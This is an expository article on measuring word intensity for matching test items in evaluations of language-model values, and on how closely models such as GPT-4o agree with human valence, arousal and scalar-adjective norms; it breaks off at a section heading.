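# Language models as raters of word intensity, and the circularity of letting a model rate its own test items

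## What is word intensity, and why must test items be matched on it?

A word's intensity is how much of a property it expresses. *Terrible* expresses more badness than *bad*, and *huge* expresses more size than *big*. Tests of what a language model values often describe two outcomes and ask the model to choose between them. A stronger word in one description can determine the choice, regardless of the model's values.

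Suppose a test item meant to measure concern for honesty asks a model whether it would rather prevent "a terrible lie told to a friend" or "a bad injury to a stranger". A model with no special concern for honesty could pick the lie because "terrible" is a stronger word than "bad". The test builder therefore can't conclude from that answer that the model puts honesty above bodily safety.

Such a choice need not be a mistake. A terrible thing is worse than a bad one, and a sensible person would usually rather prevent the worse of the two. The trouble is that the answer then reveals nothing about honesty. The options differ in the kind of harm, the adjective and the victim, and all of these push on the answer at once. As a rough sum:

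preference for preventing the lie = (lie − injury) + (terrible − bad) + (friend − stranger)

Each bracket is the amount by which that difference favours the first option. Suppose the model puts more weight on injuries than on lies, so the first bracket is −1, while the adjectives add 2 and the victims add nothing. The total is +1, so the model chooses to prevent the lie even though it gives injuries more weight, which is what the test is meant to measure. Real adjectives probably do not simply add to nouns, but a better formula would not remove the problem, because a single choice shows only whether the total is positive or negative.

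The usual remedy is matching, which means choosing items so that the conditions being compared have equal ratings on a property that is not under test. If both options have the same victim, the third bracket drops out. The second bracket is harder to remove. Using *terrible* in both options helps, but "a terrible lie" and "a terrible injury" may still differ in strength as whole phrases, and in many items the strength comes from a noun or a verb, as in *massacre* versus *killing*, so the builder needs a number for the strength of each description.

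Psychologists who study reading and memory faced this problem long before anyone tested an AI model. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, describe the typical small experiment in their field, in which the words vary on one dimension and the experimenter matches them on others, such as frequency and length. Experimenters take the ratings they need from norms, which are published average ratings of words on some dimension, or from norming, which means collecting ratings of the candidate materials before the test.

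### Intensity, valence and arousal

Valence is how negative or positive a word is, and arousal is how calming or exciting it is. Large sets of word ratings, called norms, exist for both, but the common ones have no general scale for intensity. In *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018), people rated 5,553 words on nine scales, including valence, arousal, concreteness and the age at which a person learned the word, but none for intensity.

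Valence comes closest, but a valence rating mixes direction with strength. On a scale from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), which side of the midpoint a word falls on gives its direction, and its distance from the midpoint gives something like its strength. Researchers who want only the strength therefore use the distance and ignore the direction. *Jail*, which Warriner and colleagues list at 1.91, is 3.09 points from the midpoint of 5, and *joke*, at 7.88, is 2.88 points from it. By this measure, the two words are about equally strong, though opposite in feeling. Warriner and colleagues measure the distance from the median rating and call it valence strength, while Scott and colleagues measure it from the midpoint of the scale and call it absolute valence.

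Folded valence is a flawed stand-in for intensity when choosing test items. *Jail* scores far from neutral because jails are unpleasant, though the word doesn't express a high degree of anything. *Huge* and *big* plainly differ in intensity but may hardly differ in valence. A mean near 5 is also ambiguous, since raters may agree that a word is neutral or may split between liking and disliking it. Warriner and colleagues found that people disagree more about words in the middle of the valence scale than at its ends, and disagree unusually often about swear words and sexual terms. A folded score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a word lacks intensity.

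Arousal is further from intensity, though the usual description of it makes the two easy to confuse. Warriner and colleagues describe arousal as "the intensity of emotion provoked by a stimulus", but they asked raters whether a word made them feel stimulated, excited, frenzied or jittery, or, at the other end, relaxed, calm, sluggish or sleepy. A word can express a very high degree of something and still be calming. For example, *serene* is stronger than *calm* but presumably no more exciting. Arousal is also distinct from valence, and Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, gave raters examples to keep the two apart: *murderer* is negative and active, *negligent* negative and inactive, *party* positive and active, and *flower* positive and inactive.

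Strongly positive and strongly negative words tend to be more arousing than neutral ones, so a plot of arousal against valence is U-shaped. But the tendency is weak. Warriner and colleagues found a correlation between valence and arousal of .27 among clearly positive words and −.29 among clearly negative ones. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is less than a tenth. Matching test items on arousal therefore does little to match them on intensity.

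Of the few resources with "intensity" in their names, the lexicon in *Word Affect Intensities* (Mohammad, 2017) is the closest to what a test builder wants. It has close to 6,000 entries for how much anger, fear, joy or sadness a word conveys. *Condemn*, for example, conveys more anger than *irritate*. But scores can be compared only within the same emotion. *Outraged* scores .964 for anger and *horror* scores .923 for fear, but the method does not put those two numbers on a common scale. If "a terrible lie" mostly suggests anger and "a bad injury" mostly suggests fear, the lexicon cannot rank them. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) uses "sentiment intensity" differently, to mean the degree of positive or negative valence.

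### How researchers collect ratings from people

Most norms come from rating scales. Warriner and colleagues recruited US residents on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each person rated about 350 words on one dimension, from 1 to 9. Each list began with ten words chosen to show the whole range. The researchers asked raters to report how they felt while reading each word, and to respond quickly with their first reaction. Most words received 18 to 30 usable ratings, and the mean of these is the norm. Scott and colleagues recruited raters from the University of Glasgow community, obtained about 33 ratings per word, and had each person rate a word on all nine scales. They also split some ambiguous words by sense, so *ball* the sphere and *ball* the dance have separate ratings.

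Raw human ratings need cleaning before use. In the 2013 study, the scale originally ran from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy), and many raters seem to have used it backwards, rating *jail* as very happy, for example. Warriner and colleagues therefore reversed the ratings in 9 per cent of the completed lists, and they discarded others that barely agreed with the average. These steps are reasonable, but they mean that the published mean depends partly on the researchers' decisions about which raters to trust.

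A deeper problem with rating scales is that people use the numbers differently. One rater gives *good* a 7 and another gives it an 8, though they may think the same of the word. Individual raters are also inconsistent. Kiritchenko and Mohammad showed 180 terms to the same workers twice, minutes to days apart, and in 37 per cent of cases the second rating differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average on a nine-point scale. An error of that size could easily exceed the difference between *bad* and *awful*.

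In best-worst scaling, raters compare words instead of giving them numbers. They see a few words, usually four, and pick the one with the most of the property and the one with the least. With four words, these two picks settle the order of every pair except the two words in the middle, which is five pairs out of six. Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, collected such judgements for 20,007 English words. Each word appeared in eight different sets of four, and at least six people judged each set, so each word received at least 48 judgements. A word's score is the share of times raters picked it as highest minus the share of times they picked it as lowest. For example, a word picked as highest 30 times and lowest 6 times in 48 judgements scores (30 − 6)/48, or 0.5, on a range from −1 to 1. Mohammad then rescaled the scores to run from 0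 to 1, which changes this word's score to 0.75.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a rating scale on 3,207 words and short phrases, using the same total number of judgements for each. They split the judgements into random halves, scored the terms from each half separately and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation was .98 for best-worst scaling and .95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached .95 with only about 30 per cent as many judgements. The gap was widest for awkward phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was .79 for best-worst scaling and .17 for the rating scale. There were only 83 such phrases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they matter to anyone who writes test items, because test items are phrases too.

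### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

The correlation between random halves estimates reliability, the share of variance in a set of ratings that is not random error. Reliability runs from 0, where a second group of raters would produce unrelated scores, to 1, where they would reproduce the first group's scores exactly. Mohammad pointed out in 2017 that the correlation is a lower bound for the full set's reliability, because each half contains only half the judgements. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction, estimates the full set's reliability as 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the halves.

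Reliability limits how well anything else can agree with the ratings. Treat each average rating as the raters' shared view of the word plus random error. If the error is unrelated to the other measure, then

correlation with the ratings = correlation with the shared view × √reliability

A perfect measure would correlate 1 with the shared view, so its correlation with the ratings can be at most the square root of their reliability. With a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling is √0.8, or about 0.89. If a measure has random error of its own, the ceiling falls to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A model's ratings can therefore correlate 0.85 with human norms even when two halves of the human data correlate only 0.80 with each other. This does not mean that the model measures the shared view better than people do, because both halves contain human error, while the comparison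 with the model involves that error only once.

The formula fails if the other measure reproduces the errors in the ratings as well as the shared view. Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024) report what looks like such a case in *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*. Other researchers had trained a model on the ratings of Warriner and colleagues, and its arousal estimates correlate .92 with those same ratings. The reliability of these ratings is .69, which puts the ceiling at .83, or about .90 with the Spearman–Brown correction, so a correlation of .92 is suspiciously high. The same estimates correlate only .60 and .69 with the two other sets of human arousal norms.

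Arousal is reputed to be harder to rate than valence, and in the 2013 norms it clearly was. The standard deviation of individual ratings for a word averaged 2.30 points for arousal and 1.68 for valence. Men and women agreed less about arousal than about valence, as did younger and older raters, and raters with more and less education. One plausible reason is the question itself, since people can probably tell more easily whether a word is pleasant than whether it has made them jittery. Later norms that used different questions and checks did much better.

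| Norms | Terms | Method | Reliability, valence | Reliability, arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner and colleagues, 2013 | 13,915 | scale from 1 to 9 | .91 | .69 |
| Mohammad, 2018 | 20,007 | best-worst scaling | .95 | .90 |
| Mohammad, 2025 | about 35,000 new | scale from −3 to 3 | .99 | .98 |

The high reliability in the last row is surprising, because the 2025 lexicon went back to a rating scale and used only about eight ratings per term. Two features of its procedure may account for much of the gain. Mohammad told raters to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with, whereas the 2013 raters had reported their own feelings. He also excluded raters who scored below 80 per cent on check questions with predetermined answers. Both steps remove disagreement, some of which may reflect real differences between people rather than carelessness. Arousal ratings are therefore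 not inherently unreliable, but high reliability may partly result from asking a narrower question.

A set of norms can be highly reliable and still disagree with another set. Martínez and colleagues correlated three sets of human norms: the 2013 norms, the Glasgow norms and the 2018 best-worst norms. The correlations were .86 to .92 for valence but only .54 to .68 for arousal. Random error cannot fully explain the lower agreement on arousal. Given their arousal reliabilities of .69 and .90, the 2013 and 2018 norms could have correlated at about .79 if they had measured the same thing. Martínez and colleagues found .68, and Mohammad reported .62 in 2018. Raters who report a feeling and raters who judge what a word goes with seem to be answering somewhat different questions. Anyone who wants intensity ratings for test items faces the same problem with less guidance, because there is no standard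 question about intensity.

Published norms usually won't contain the test items either. The 2025 lexicon covers some 10,000 phrases, but they are common expressions and won't include "a terrible lie told to a friend", so the test builder has to collect new ratings. Human ratings can be cheap. In 2012 a rater received 75 cents for a list of about 350 words, which took around 14 minutes, or roughly three dollars an hour. Twenty raters for one list therefore cost 15 dollars, plus the cost of recruitment, checks and data cleaning. Asking a language model is quicker. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) say that using models for norming is rapidly gaining popularity, but they do not recommend publishing model-made norms unless someone has validated the procedure against human data.

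Whether a model may supply the ratings depends on how closely its ratings agree with people's, and on whether that agreement holds for words that differ only in strength, such as *good*, *great* and *wonderful*.

The test builder must also decide whose intensity the ratings should describe. Human-perceived intensity is the intensity that a group of people attributes to a word or phrase. The builder should state which group, because American crowd workers and Glasgow students may not hear *terrible* alike. Model-represented intensity is the intensity that the tested model encodes for the word or phrase and that can affect its choices. Suppose a panel of people rates "a terrible lie" and "a bad injury" as equally strong, while the tested model encodes the first as far stronger. The builder has matched the pair on human ratings, but the adjective can still determine the model's answer. Matching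 on the model's own ratings might remove that difference, but then the choice of test items would depend partly on the model being tested.

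## How closely do language models' ratings agree with people's?

For valence, the best model tested agrees with human norms about as well as two sets of human norms agree with each other. Agreement is lower for arousal, but the human norms also agree less with each other there. For metaphors and whole sentences, agreement ranges from good to worthless, depending on the property being rated. Hardly any of this evidence concerns intensity, so a test builder has to rely on evidence about the most similar properties.

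### How researchers get a rating from a model

Martínez and colleagues sent GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, a short prompt for each word or phrase. For valence, they asked it to rate how reading the expression "makes a person feel", from 1 for very negative to 9 for very positive, and to answer only with a number. They also gave it anchor words as examples for each end of the scale: *pedophile*, *AIDS* and *wreck* at 1, and *vacation*, *fantastic* and *laugh* at 9.

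Anchor words serve the same purpose as the ten words that opened each list in the 2013 human study. Without them, a model may use too little of the scale, such as only the range from 2 to 4, as Conde and colleagues warn in their guide to norming with models. For GPT-4o, the prompt's wording seems to matter little. Martínez and colleagues found that anchor words improved the correlation with human concreteness ratings only slightly. Reversing the valence scale lowered correlations by .01 or .02, and the other changes they tried shifted correlations by less than .04. They also found that rating expressions singly gave better results than asking the model which of two was more concrete. That is a little surprising, since people rate more reliably when they compare words than when they assign numbers to them.

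Each word needs a fresh query, because words earlier in the same conversation can shift a model's rating. The guide suggests running the list twice in different orders and suspecting a problem if the two sets of ratings correlate below .96. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*, ran this check with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, and the two runs correlated above .96.

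Collecting ratings through a chat website is riskier than through a programming interface, because the user can't fix the settings. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had GPT models rate metaphors in two separate sessions. Through the programming interface, where the researchers could set the randomness to zero, ratings from the two sessions correlated at .97 or more. Through the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated at only .66 to .91.

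The number a model prints is also coarser than the information behind it. A model generates text by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Before it answers a rating question, it has therefore given a probability to each point on the scale, and researchers can often read these probabilities and use them as weights. For "shoot a film", on a concreteness scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave 4 a probability of .646, 3 a probability of .346, 5 a probability of .006 and 2 a probability of .001. The weighted sum is

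4 × .646 + 3 × .346 + 5 × .006 + 2 × .001 = 3.654

and dividing by the total probability, .999, gives 3.66.

A researcher who kept only the most likely answer would record a 4 for this phrase and for any phrase where the model is nearly certain of 4. The weighted average distinguishes them. Across 62,889 expressions, using it raised the correlation with human ratings only slightly, from .798 to .812. The weighted average probably matters more for matching, where the builder has to separate items with similar ratings.

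When a model's probabilities aren't available, researchers can ask it the same question several times, with some randomness, and average the answers. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, did this with ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For every model, averaging five answers predicted human ratings better than taking the single most likely answer, by a mean of .03. However, these models' ratings agreed only moderately with people's (mean correlations of .48 to .67 over 14 norms).

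A weighted average only loosely resembles the mean of a panel of raters. A probability of .346 for the answer 3 describes one model's next token, and the share of people who would choose 3 may not be close to a third.

### Single words

Martínez and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the valence and arousal of the 13,914 words in the 2013 norms. They correlated its ratings with those norms and, for the words in common, with the Glasgow norms and the 2018 best-worst norms. The table shows how closely each set of human ratings correlates with GPT-4o's ratings and with the other two human sets.

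| Human norms | Valence: GPT-4o | Valence: other human sets | Arousal: GPT-4o | Arousal: other human sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner and colleagues, 2013 | .90 | .92 and .86 | .74 | .61 and .68 |
| Scott and colleagues (Glasgow norms) | .93 | .92 and .90 | .56 | .61 and .54 |
| Mohammad, 2018 | .87 | .86 and .90 | .81 | .68 and .54 |

In every row, GPT-4o agrees with the human norms at least as well as at least one of the two other human sets does. If an experimenter had matched words on the 2013 valence norms, redoing the matching with GPT-4o's ratings would reshuffle the words about as much as redoing it with another published set. Psychologists have long treated those published sets as interchangeable for many purposes.

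The model and people may still disagree about a particular word, and their disagreement may differ in kind from disagreement between two groups of people. Two groups of people differ partly by chance, and that part shrinks as more people rate each word. A model's deviations from human ratings can be systematic, in which case asking it again produces the same deviation. For example, Conde and colleagues' guide cites earlier work by Sean Trott, who found that GPT-4 consistently overrated how similar antonyms are.

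On arousal, GPT-4o agrees with the 2018 norms about as well as a second set of human ratings does. Its raw correlation with them is higher than that of the 2013 norms (.81 against .68), but mostly because both human sets contain random error and GPT-4o's ratings contain very little. Correcting for this error, using the reliabilities of .69 and .90 given earlier, raises the correlations to about .85 for GPT-4o and .86 for the 2013 norms.

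Language models are a modest improvement on older methods. Before researchers could ask a model for ratings, they predicted them from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise the contexts in which a word appears. The word-vector estimates that Hollis and colleagues published in 2017 correlate .81 to .84 with the three human sets for valence and .56 to .71 for arousal. In the German study, word-vector estimates were slightly better than GPT-4o-mini's on arousal, though researchers had fitted those estimates to some of the same human ratings. GPT-4o-mini's valence ratings correlated above .75 with each of six German sets, mostly above .80, while the human sets all correlated above .80 with one another.

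Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) reached similar figures with a different method in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*. They ran GPT-4o through human rating tasks twenty times, as though it were twenty participants, and averaged the results. The averages correlated with people's at .89 for valence and .81 for arousal on OASIS, a standard set of images, and at .90 and .79 on ANEW, an older set of rated English words.

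They also asked how much happiness, anger, sadness, fear or disgust each word conveyed, from "not at all" to "extremely". On these scales, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at .89 to .93. Of the single-word ratings discussed here, these come closest to measuring intensity, so the agreement is encouraging. But much of it may come from the easier task of separating, say, sad words from words that have nothing to do with sadness. A model that does this can score well even if it puts *gloom* and *grief* in the wrong order.

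Ogg and colleagues had to drop items that triggered a model's content filter. The guide to norming reports that a model can also skip a taboo word and go on to the next, so that later ratings can end up beside the wrong words. Both problems matter for tests of values because descriptions of serious harm seem likely to cause them.

Good results for one model or one property are also weak evidence about others. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rate *bicycle* 6.81 for concreteness and *bid* 3.42. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, rated them 4.73 and 4.50, hardly distinguishing them. Agreement was generally lower, including for GPT-4o, on how strongly people experience a word through each sense. People rate *lemon* 4.45 out of 5 for taste, and GPT-4o rated it 4.49, but Google's Gemma-2-9B rated it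 0.01. A test builder therefore can't rely on a check of a model's valence ratings to validate its intensity ratings.

### Phrases, metaphors and sentences

Test items are phrases and sentences, for which there is less evidence. GPT-4o's concreteness ratings correlated .81 with people's across 62,889 phrases such as "bird watcher" and "zone in". Martínez and colleagues consider this close to the most one could expect, because the human ratings have a reliability of .84. By the square-root rule given earlier, however, the ceiling is about .92, so a higher correlation is possible.

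For valence, the researchers had no large set of human phrase ratings to compare with GPT-4o's, so they collected a small one. A program picked 96 familiar phrases at random, 12 from each of eight bands of GPT-4o's valence scale. The researchers used a program because they might themselves have picked phrases whose valence was obvious to them. Sixteen Americans rated the phrases, and their ratings correlated .95 with GPT-4o's. For arousal, 23 people rated 96 phrases chosen the same way, and the correlation was .92.

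Each figure is higher than any that GPT-4o achieved for the same property on single words. Part of the reason may be that people received nearly the same instructions as the model. The choice of phrases also helped, as Martínez and colleagues point out, because it covered the whole scale evenly. Most phrases in ordinary use are near the middle of the scale for valence and towards the calm end for arousal, so a sample with as many extreme phrases as neutral ones contains far more pairs that are easy to rank.

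The correlation between GPT-4o's concreteness ratings and people's dropped to .56 on 486 common idioms. In nine of the ten largest disagreements, including "sit on the fence", GPT-4o rated the idiom as more abstract than people did, the opposite of what we would expect if it took idioms too literally.

For metaphors, agreement depends heavily on which quality is being rated. Mangiaterra and colleagues had three GPT models rate 687 metaphors in English and Italian. The models' ratings of how comprehensible the English metaphors were had correlations of .69 to .79 with people's ratings. The correlations for familiarity were .50 to .64 in English and .20 to .65 in Italian, and those for how easily a metaphor calls up a mental picture were .37 to .65. GPT-4o usually agreed with people most closely, but it had the lowest correlation of the three models, .37, for mental pictures in English.

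In *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence* (Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg, 2026), language models agreed with people more about how familiar metaphors are than about how apt they are. Eight open-weight models rated 300 two-word metaphors such as "sharp mind". Their familiarity ratings correlated .58 to .77 with people's when each metaphor was shown in a sentence. Their ratings of aptness, meaning how well *sharp* captures something about a mind, correlated only .24 to .47 with people's. Noise in the human ratings can't explain correlations that low, because the human aptness ratings have reliabilities of .70 and .78.

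Pissani and colleagues suggest that familiarity is easy for a model to rate because it follows how often words occur together, which the model can learn directly from text, while aptness is harder because it requires judging how two words relate. If they are right, phrase intensity could also be hard to rate, since the intensity of "a terrible lie" depends on how *terrible* changes the meaning of *lie*.

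The same study shows that a model's ratings can be consistent and still differ from people's. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the largest of the eight models, gave nearly the same aptness ratings on three separate runs, with a reliability of .92, but those ratings correlated with people's at only .41 to .46. The results were worse on a smaller set of 24 metaphors that an earlier experiment had used. No model's aptness ratings correlated significantly with people's on that set, and only half of the models' familiarity ratings did. A test of values may well have no more than 24 items.

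Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026), in *To Words and Beyond*, moved on to whole sentences, though they studied memorability and reading time, not valence or intensity. They asked GPT-4o-mini and two open-weight models how memorable each of 2,500 sentences was. The models' answers were essentially uncorrelated with how accurately people had recognised those sentences in an experiment, whether the prompt contained no examples or three.

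The models did better on some reading times. When readers pressed a key to reveal each word, the models' estimates without examples explained at most 5 per cent of the variation. When a camera tracked readers' eye movements, the estimates explained 27 per cent without examples and 35 per cent with them. Fine-tuning (further training) on a few hundred sentences with their human scores raised the share explained for memorability to between 45 and 49 per cent, but it made both open-weight models' estimates worse on the eye-tracking data.

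Memorability is a poor guide to intensity, however, because people are bad at judging memorability themselves. Their guesses about how memorable a sentence is correlate only .24 with how well others remember it. Human-perceived intensity is itself a judgement, which makes it much more like valence. The memorability result therefore doesn't show that models will fail at rating the intensity of sentences, but it does show that we can't assume they will succeed just because they rate single words well.

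### What a correlation hides

Shifting or stretching all of a model's ratings by a constant doesn't change their correlation with people's ratings. If people rate three words 3, 4 and 5, and a model rates them 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the gaps between the model's ratings are twice as large.

Martínez and colleagues found that GPT-4o gives more extreme ratings than the human norms contain, probably because a human norm averages many people, few of whom choose the ends of the scale. For example, GPT-4o rated *bicycle* 7 and *bid* 2.96, a difference of 4.04 points, compared with 3.39 points in people's ratings. On arousal, GPT-4o placed more words at the calm end than the 2013 raters did. Pissani and colleagues also found that their models used both ends of the scale more than people did. A test builder who allows matched items to differ by up to half a point therefore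 applies a different standard on a model's scale than on a human one.

The ratings also cluster around whole numbers. Even a weighted average lands near a whole number when the model puts most of its probability on one answer. This is a problem for matching, because two phrases that both score close to 2 look well matched, though people might rate one 1.6 and the other 2.4. Asking for decimals may not help. Conde and colleagues' guide describes a study of the age at which people learn words, in which GPT-4o still tended to give whole numbers after researchers told it decimals were allowed and fine-tuned it on 2,000 ratings that included them.

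Martínez and colleagues suggest using ranks in place of raw ratings. Rank correlations for valence are nearly as high, at .86 to .92, so ranking loses little agreement. Ranks remove the stretch, but they also discard the size of the gaps between ratings, which a test builder needs to match items. Where many ratings are close together, a trivial difference in rating can become a large difference in rank.

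In their study of eight models, Conde and colleagues recommend computing both the ordinary correlation and the rank correlation between the models' ratings and people's, then repeating both after rounding the ratings to whole numbers. If rounding changes the results much, the agreement depended on differences such as 1.01 versus 1.02, which no reader would notice.

For matching, though, the most serious limitation is range. A correlation over a whole dictionary rewards a model for telling very bad things from very good ones. A builder who needs several equally strong descriptions of harm is working in one small corner of the scale. Suppose the model's ratings there spread only a fraction *u* as widely as over the whole dictionary, while its errors stay the same size. A standard formula then gives

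correlation in the narrow range = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

where *r* is the correlation over the full range. With *r* at .90 and the spread cut to a quarter, the correlation falls to .46. GPT-4o's result on idioms may be an example. Most idioms are abstract, so their concreteness ratings cover less of the scale, and halving the spread would by itself take the correlation from .81 to .57, almost exactly the drop that Martínez and colleagues observed.

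Averages also hide how much people disagree. Ogg and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings of a single item varied less across twenty runs than ratings from different people did. Consistent ratings across runs therefore don't show that people agree about a word. A test builder still needs human raters to measure how much people disagree about swear words and other divisive terms.

### Published norms in the training data

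The human norms for single words were all online before OpenAI trained GPT-4o, so its training text may have included them. Researchers call this contamination. If a model reproduces numbers it has stored, its correlation with those numbers doesn't show how well it will rate new items. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't check directly.

The version of GPT-3 that other researchers trained on the 2013 norms correlates .97 with them for valence and .92 for arousal. GPT-4o's correlations with those norms are only .90 and .74, and it agrees better with other human sets on both measures. GPT-4o therefore probably did not copy the 2013 norms wholesale, though all of the published sets together may have had some influence on its ratings.

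The better check uses ratings that didn't exist when the developers trained the model. Martínez and colleagues' two sets of 96 phrases meet this condition, and agreement on them was very high. They conclude that GPT-4o's estimates are also good for items outside its training data, and the evidence supports this. Published norms may still have helped the model, though. A phrase such as "summer vacation" is new to the norms, but *vacation* has had a published rating since 2013, and a model that had stored that rating could use it. In the metaphor study, Mangiaterra and colleagues point out that 364 of their 687 metaphors weren't online before the GPT models' stated training cutoff.

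Conde and colleagues' guide adds three checks for contamination. With a fully open model, researchers can search the training data for the norms. With a closed one, they can apply statistical tests for memorised text, but these can miss it. They can also use norms published after the model's cutoff date, though only the developer can verify that date. Test builders have an advantage over most researchers because their items are usually new, and a few dozen fresh human ratings of them will be free of contamination.

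The problem is likely to grow with newer models. Martínez and colleagues have put GPT-4o's ratings of 126,397 words and 63,680 phrases online, and models trained since then may have had them in their training data. If so, a newer model could agree closely with GPT-4o without giving independent support to those ratings.

Most of the favourable figures above come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024. The 2026 studies of open-weight models used models from 2025 or earlier, and no comparison with human norms was found for a model released in 2026. Current models may well do better, but Pissani and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's size and its agreement with people, so greater capability is weak evidence of closer agreement. A builder who takes ratings from a newer model can't rely on GPT-4o's correlations and needs to measure that model's agreement with people.

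## Can models rank words of different strength on the same scale?

Language models can order words such as *good*, *great* and *wonderful* by strength much better than chance, but they make many errors. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people on 67, 74 and 85 per cent of pairs in three sets of adjectives. The tests date from 2023, and no published study seems to have repeated them on a current model.

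### From correlations to pairs of words

A test builder matching descriptions of harm needs to tell *bad*, *awful* and *terrible* apart. But as shown earlier, a correlation of .90 over a whole dictionary can fall to about .46 among words whose ratings spread only a quarter as widely.

We can turn these correlations into error rates. If the model's ratings and people's follow a joint bell curve, the chance that the model puts two randomly chosen words in the same order as people do is

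½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. That gives 86 per cent for a correlation of .90 and 65 per cent for .46. A model with an excellent overall correlation could therefore get about one in three pairs of similar words the wrong way round.

These figures assume a bell curve, a straight-line relationship between the two sets of ratings, and equally large errors across the scale. Errors among very bad words could well be smaller, because people disagree less about them, or larger, because GPT-4o's ratings cluster near whole numbers. The figures are a reason to test models on similar words, but they can't replace that test.

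The same drop appears in measurements of the warmth of a chatbot's replies. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) used a probe, a simple statistical model, to score replies that language models had written at five levels of warmth. The probe ordered 95 per cent of cold–warm pairs correctly, but only 71 per cent of pairs from adjacent levels. It put all five replies to a prompt in the right order 18 per cent of the time.

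### Scales that people have ranked

A scalar adjective names a degree on a scale. A full scale runs between opposites, as in *hideous*, *ugly*, *pretty*, *beautiful*, *gorgeous*. Researchers usually split it into two half-scales, each ordered from weak to strong: *ugly*, *hideous* and *pretty*, *beautiful*, *gorgeous*. All the words on a half-scale point in the same direction, so ranking them tests only judgments of strength.

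Most of the research uses three sets of English half-scales. Gerard de Melo and Mohit Bansal took theirs from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and two native speakers judged how strong each word was. Anne Cocos and colleagues started from a database of paraphrases and had crowd workers decide which words belonged together and then rank them. Bryan Wilkinson and Tim Oates gave crowd workers a few seed words, such as *huge* and *microscopic*, and asked for similar ones.

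| Dataset | Half-scales | Pairs | Half-scales with ties | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Melo and Bansal, 2013 | 87 | 548 | 44% | *soft* < *quiet* < *inaudible* < *silent* |
| Cocos and colleagues, 2018 | 79 | 330 | 30% | *scary* = *frightening* < *terrifying* |
| Wilkinson and Oates, 2016 | 21 | 61 | 0% | *bad* < *awful* < *terrible* < *horrible* |

These datasets record how words rank by intensity, but not how far apart they are. People may hear a large difference between *bad* and *awful* and almost none between *terrible* and *horrible*, but the ranking wouldn't show this. So even a model that ordered every pair correctly might give ratings too distorted for matching words by intensity.

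### The difference-vector method

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, looked for intensity inside BERT, a small language model from Google. When BERT reads a sentence, each of its layers represents every word as a vector, and the numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. The method has four steps:

1. Put every adjective on a half-scale into the same ten sentences, and record its vector in each.
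2. Subtract the weakest adjective's vector from the strongest's. Subtracting *pretty* from *gorgeous* should remove the beauty they share and leave the difference in strength.
3. Average these differences over the sentences and over many half-scales, to get one direction that stands for intensity.
4. Rank the words on a new half-scale by how closely their vectors point in that direction.

The measure in the last step is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In symbols,

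**d** = average of (**v**<sub>strongest</sub> − **v**<sub>weakest</sub>)

score of word *a* = cos(**v**<sub>*a*</sub>, **d**)

The researchers took the direction from one dataset and tested it on another, leaving out half-scales whose weakest or strongest word also appeared in the test set. At best, BERT ordered 65 per cent of pairs correctly in de Melo and Bansal's set, 74 per cent in Cocos and colleagues' and 93 per cent in Wilkinson and Oates's. These figures somewhat overstate BERT's accuracy, because they come from whichever layer did best on the test.

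Weak words tend to be more common, so chance is too easy a baseline. In 75 per cent of the half-scales, the weakest word is more frequent than the strongest. Ranking rarer words as stronger scored 58, 61 and 75 per cent. BERT's activations therefore contain information about strength beyond word frequency, though the gain on the largest set was only seven points.

A single pair of words was enough to find a usable direction. Subtracting *good* from *awesome* gave 65 and 71 per cent on the two larger sets, but subtracting *bad* from *horrible* gave only 61 and 65 per cent. The weaker result is a concern for anyone matching descriptions of harm, because these are mostly negative. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that BERT represents negative words less well because they are rarer. But an older kind of word vector did better with the negative pair, which they acknowledge rarity can't explain.

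The scores also don't seem to measure how much intensity a word has. In *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking* (2021), the same researchers tried to use them to separate scalar adjectives from adjectives such as *wooden*, which classify things but have no degrees. Such adjectives should lie at right angles to the intensity direction, so their scores should be near zero. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind, this rule was right only 55 per cent of the time, while a classifier that used the full BERT vectors was right 95 per cent of the time. The direction in this test came from a single pair, and a better direction might give better results. For now, even if the scores help to rank *bad* and *awful*, there is little reason to trust them to compare *awful* with a word from another scale.

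### The phrase-probability method

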